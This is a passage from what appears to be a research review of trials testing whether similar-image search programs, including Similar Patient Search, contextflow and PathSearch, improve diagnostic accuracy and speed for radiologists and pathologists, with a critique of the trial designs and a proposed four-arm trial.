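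Böttcher and colleagues report that two residents' accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.302). The higher figure comes from a different set of 14 scans, for which the residents could choose whether to use the image-search program. On the scans they read both without and with the program, their correct answers rose from 10 to 13 out of 28, and one resident accounted for the whole difference. A third reader, an experienced radiologist, read every scan with the program, so there is no reading without it for comparison. The radiologist found the search results relevant for 27 of 28 scans, while the residents found them relevant in 32 of the 61 readings in which they used the program.

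### Why the improvements range from 2 to 55 points

Students in the study by Pogarell and colleagues improved by an average of 55 points, but radiologists in the study by Röhrich and colleagues improved by less than 2. Much of the difference probably depends on what readers could use when they didn't have the program. In the studies by Pogarell and colleagues and by Haubold and colleagues, they had no reference material, and the average improvements were 15 to 55 points. In the other three studies, readers could use their normal references throughout, and the improvements were between 2 and 15 points. Haubold and colleagues accept that their study can't show whether the program helps more than well-written books.

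The students tested by Pogarell and colleagues averaged 85% with Similar Patient Search, while the residents tested by Haubold and colleagues reached only 34% with a version of the same program. The students had a short patient history for each scan and could use the program to filter results by tags such as "infectious" or smoking status, whereas the residents knew only the patient's age and sex. Pogarell and colleagues had also picked representative scans of diseases that the program covered, so the students' cases were probably easier.

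The number of possible diagnoses matters too. Choe and colleagues used four diseases, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time. Haubold and colleagues had readers choose from a list of 85. With that many, a program can help just by suggesting a disease the reader hadn't thought of, and a list of names without pictures might do this equally well. The two studies that found large improvements with Similar Patient Search also let readers enter up to three diagnoses and counted the answer as right if any of them was correct. A reader could therefore enter the program's first three suggestions.

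The contextflow prototype offered less of this kind of help. Its stored scans were labelled with visible patterns (19 in all, such as "honeycombing") instead of confirmed diagnoses, although it also listed diseases that can cause each pattern. Röhrich and colleagues recommend adding diagnoses to the case base. This program produced the smallest improvement, which fits the idea that most of the benefit comes from diagnostic labels, but the study also had one of the stricter comparisons, which could also explain the result.

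Less experienced readers often benefited more. Students with Similar Patient Search did better than residents without it, and in the skin study by Tschandl and colleagues, the least experienced participants gained most from the probabilities. These results can't show whether readers compare the cases or just copy the diagnoses they are shown, because inexperienced readers have the most to gain either way.

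In four of the five lung studies, readers diagnosed the same scans twice, first without the program and then with it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice or from remembering the scans. Haubold and colleagues tested this by having three residents read the scans again without the program a year later. The residents' scores were not significantly higher than in the earlier round with the program, but they rose again when the residents repeated the task with the program the same day. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although the residents could easily have remembered the scans in the same-day repeat.

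### A trial with stricter controls

Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, avoided several of these problems. They asked 36 radiologists to diagnose lesions in and around the eye, which most radiologists rarely see, from MRI scans. Each radiologist read eight different scans, four with a search program and four without. Half had the program for the first four and half for the last four, so practice could not favour either condition. Everyone could use websites and other normal references throughout.

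The program compared the new image with stored cases of 77 confirmed conditions and showed the conditions in order of similarity. A specialist judged the answers without knowing which readings were done with the program, and counted an answer as correct if it would have led to the right treatment.

Accuracy was 63.2% without the program and 73.6% with it (p = 0.049). This is the best evidence so far that similar-image search can help doctors who already have other references. But the difference is only just statistically significant, and one or two different answers could have made it non-significant.

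Rumberger and colleagues emphasize a larger difference. Radiologists were right 55.9% of the time when they used only their normal references, 70.6% when they used only the search program, and 83.3% when they used both. However, the radiologists chose what to use for each scan, so these figures cover different scans. When they didn't have the program, they diagnosed 43 of 144 scans without looking anything up, and the published totals imply that they got about 80% of those right. When they had it, they skipped the search for only 11 scans. The program's accuracy figures therefore include many easy scans of the kind that the figure for normal references leaves out.

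The program also appeared to make some diagnoses worse. Readers were less accurate with it on nine of the 48 scans, and on three of those the number of correct answers fell from two out of three to none. With so few readers per scan, chance could explain some of these drops. Rumberger and colleagues did not test whether confusing or irrelevant cases had misled anyone. They suggest showing how reliable each search is.

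Radiologists' accuracy in diagnosing a condition showed no clear relation to how well the program retrieved it. If they had mainly copied the labels, they would probably have done best on the conditions that the program retrieved best. The lack of a clear relation is weak evidence against copying, because each condition appeared in only a few scans.

### Does the search save time?

Whether a search adds or saves time depends on what the doctor would otherwise do. In the skin study by Tschandl and colleagues, participants without help just answered, so looking at 28 pictures roughly tripled the time. Haubold and colleagues also compared using the program with using no references, and the program added about 45 seconds per scan. In the second half of the session it added only 13 seconds, probably because the residents had got used to it.

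A similar-image search program replaces some of the searches doctors would otherwise make in other references. Radiologists in the MRI trial consulted the reference website Radiopaedia for 60% of scans without the program and 18% with it, while their use of Google fell from 38% to 10%. The average time per scan hardly changed, at 260 seconds without the program and 257 with it.

Röhrich and colleagues report a larger reduction in reading time, 31.3%, but this estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the reader and for whether they looked anything up. The unadjusted average fell by about 20%. The radiologists did every reading with the program months after the readings without it, so some of this reduction may reflect their extra experience.

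The residents tested by Böttcher and colleagues spent less time looking at the scan when they had to use the program (a median of 54 seconds instead of 104) and more time on research (81 instead of 31). They had seen those scans before, which may explain part of the change. But if doctors do look at the patient's scan less because they are reading about other patients, that could be a real drawback even when the total time is similar.

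Doctors may also stop using a program they find unhelpful. When the residents could choose, they used the program for 18 of 28 readings in one session and 15 of 28 in a later one. Nearly all of the radiologists in the MRI trial used the program they were given, but each had it for only four scans.

### Pathology search built on foundation models

Newer search programs for pathology use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many tasks. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program, PathSearch. A pathology slide is so large that a single embedding can lose a small but decisive area of tumour. PathSearch therefore compares slides using a fixed set of embeddings for each slide's most informative parts. It also calculates one embedding for the whole slide,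 trained to match the text of the pathology report, so that pathologists can search with words.

Four pathologists diagnosed slides with and without PathSearch. With it, their average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 86.0%, and their confidence from 7.77 to 8.44. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.33 to 0.63.

The labels could also explain these results. In separate tests without pathologists, the most common label among the five nearest slides was correct for 82.7% to 92.0% of slides in three of the test collections. Higher agreement does not prove better judgment, because readers who follow the same suggestions will agree more even if the suggestions are wrong. This also applies to the lung study by Choe and colleagues, where agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.47.

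Other work on pathology search still measures only label accuracy. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) describes a search of 137 tumours of 12 types, using foundation models without further training. The four models had average F1 scores, which account for both missed and false identifications, of 69.0% to 76.6% on the five types with at least ten cases. This shows that a hospital could make its own archive searchable without the expense of training a model, but the study did not test whether pathologists would diagnose more accurately with such a search.

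Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) review image retrieval in radiology in a paper also called *Mind the Gap*. They conclude that hospitals have adopted little of this technology, and call for trials that follow doctors at work in several hospitals. They also say that no commercial system exists for clinical radiology, although Pogarell and colleagues and Böttcher and colleagues both describe Similar Patient Search as commercially available. They list a 2025 trial in which nine readers looked for a common pattern of lung scarring in 100 scans. Seeing the three most similar scans with their classifications made readers more accurate and increased their agreement with one another.

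### Who built and tested the programs

Developers took part in most of these trials. Pogarell and colleagues include a Siemens employee, and Haubold and colleagues include employees of Siemens and of Thieme, which publishes the program's reference text. Röhrich and colleagues list Contextflow among their affiliations and tested its prototype. The company Coreline Soft states in *Deep learning based ILD diagnosis by chest CT* that the 2022 study by Choe and colleagues used its algorithm. Gassner and colleagues, Rumberger and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues tested programs they had built themselves.

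Developers can make choices that favour their program, such as which scans to include and what to compare it with, though their involvement doesn't make the results wrong. Böttcher and colleagues, who list no company affiliation, tested a commercial product and found no significant improvement in accuracy, but their study was too small to detect a moderate one. Tschandl and colleagues tested a search program they had built themselves and still reported that it failed. Their competing-interest statement lists fees and a research grant to Tschandl, one author's employment at IBM, and another's shares in skin-imaging companies. None of these is an obvious reason to report that similar images don't help.

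### Separating the cases from their labels

None of these trials can say how much the pictures themselves contributed, because readers got the pictures together with labels, and often with reference text as well. A trial could separate them by assigning doctors at random to four displays, each of which changes one thing:

| Display | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| Normal references only | – |
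| Label counts for the six nearest cases, such as "five melanomas, one mole" | The labels |
| Six randomly chosen cases with those same labels | Pictures of those conditions |
| The six nearest cases with their labels | Similarity to the new case |

Suppose doctors scored 62%, 80%, 81% and 85% with these displays. The labels would then account for 18 points of the improvement, the example pictures for one and similarity for four. Because the last two displays have the same labels, comparing them tests whether closeness in the learned space helps doctors. Researchers could also compare an ordinary space with a human-aligned one by retrieving cases with the same mix of labels from each.

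Reference text would have to be available with every display or with none. As in the MRI trial, each doctor should see each scan only once, half the doctors should start with each condition, and the main analysis should compare results by what doctors had available, not by what they chose to use.

The trial would also need enough cases in which the most common label is wrong. At the rate in the study by Gassner and colleagues, 100 images would include only about ten. Researchers could include more of these cases, report accuracy on them separately, and weight the overall results to match normal practice. If doctors reject more wrong labels when they see the nearest cases than when they see only the counts, the pictures are helping them judge. Fewer rejections would mean that the similar images make wrong labels more convincing, as they did for lay people judging dog breeds. Tschandl and colleagues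 ran part of such a test, using probabilities. When they altered the network's output to favour a random wrong diagnosis, the median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5% to a loss of 6.3%, and the altered output misled even experts.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85%, researchers would need about 900 independent readings per display. In practice they would need more, because readings by the same doctor or of the same scan are not independent. The MRI trial had 144 readings with the program and 144 without.
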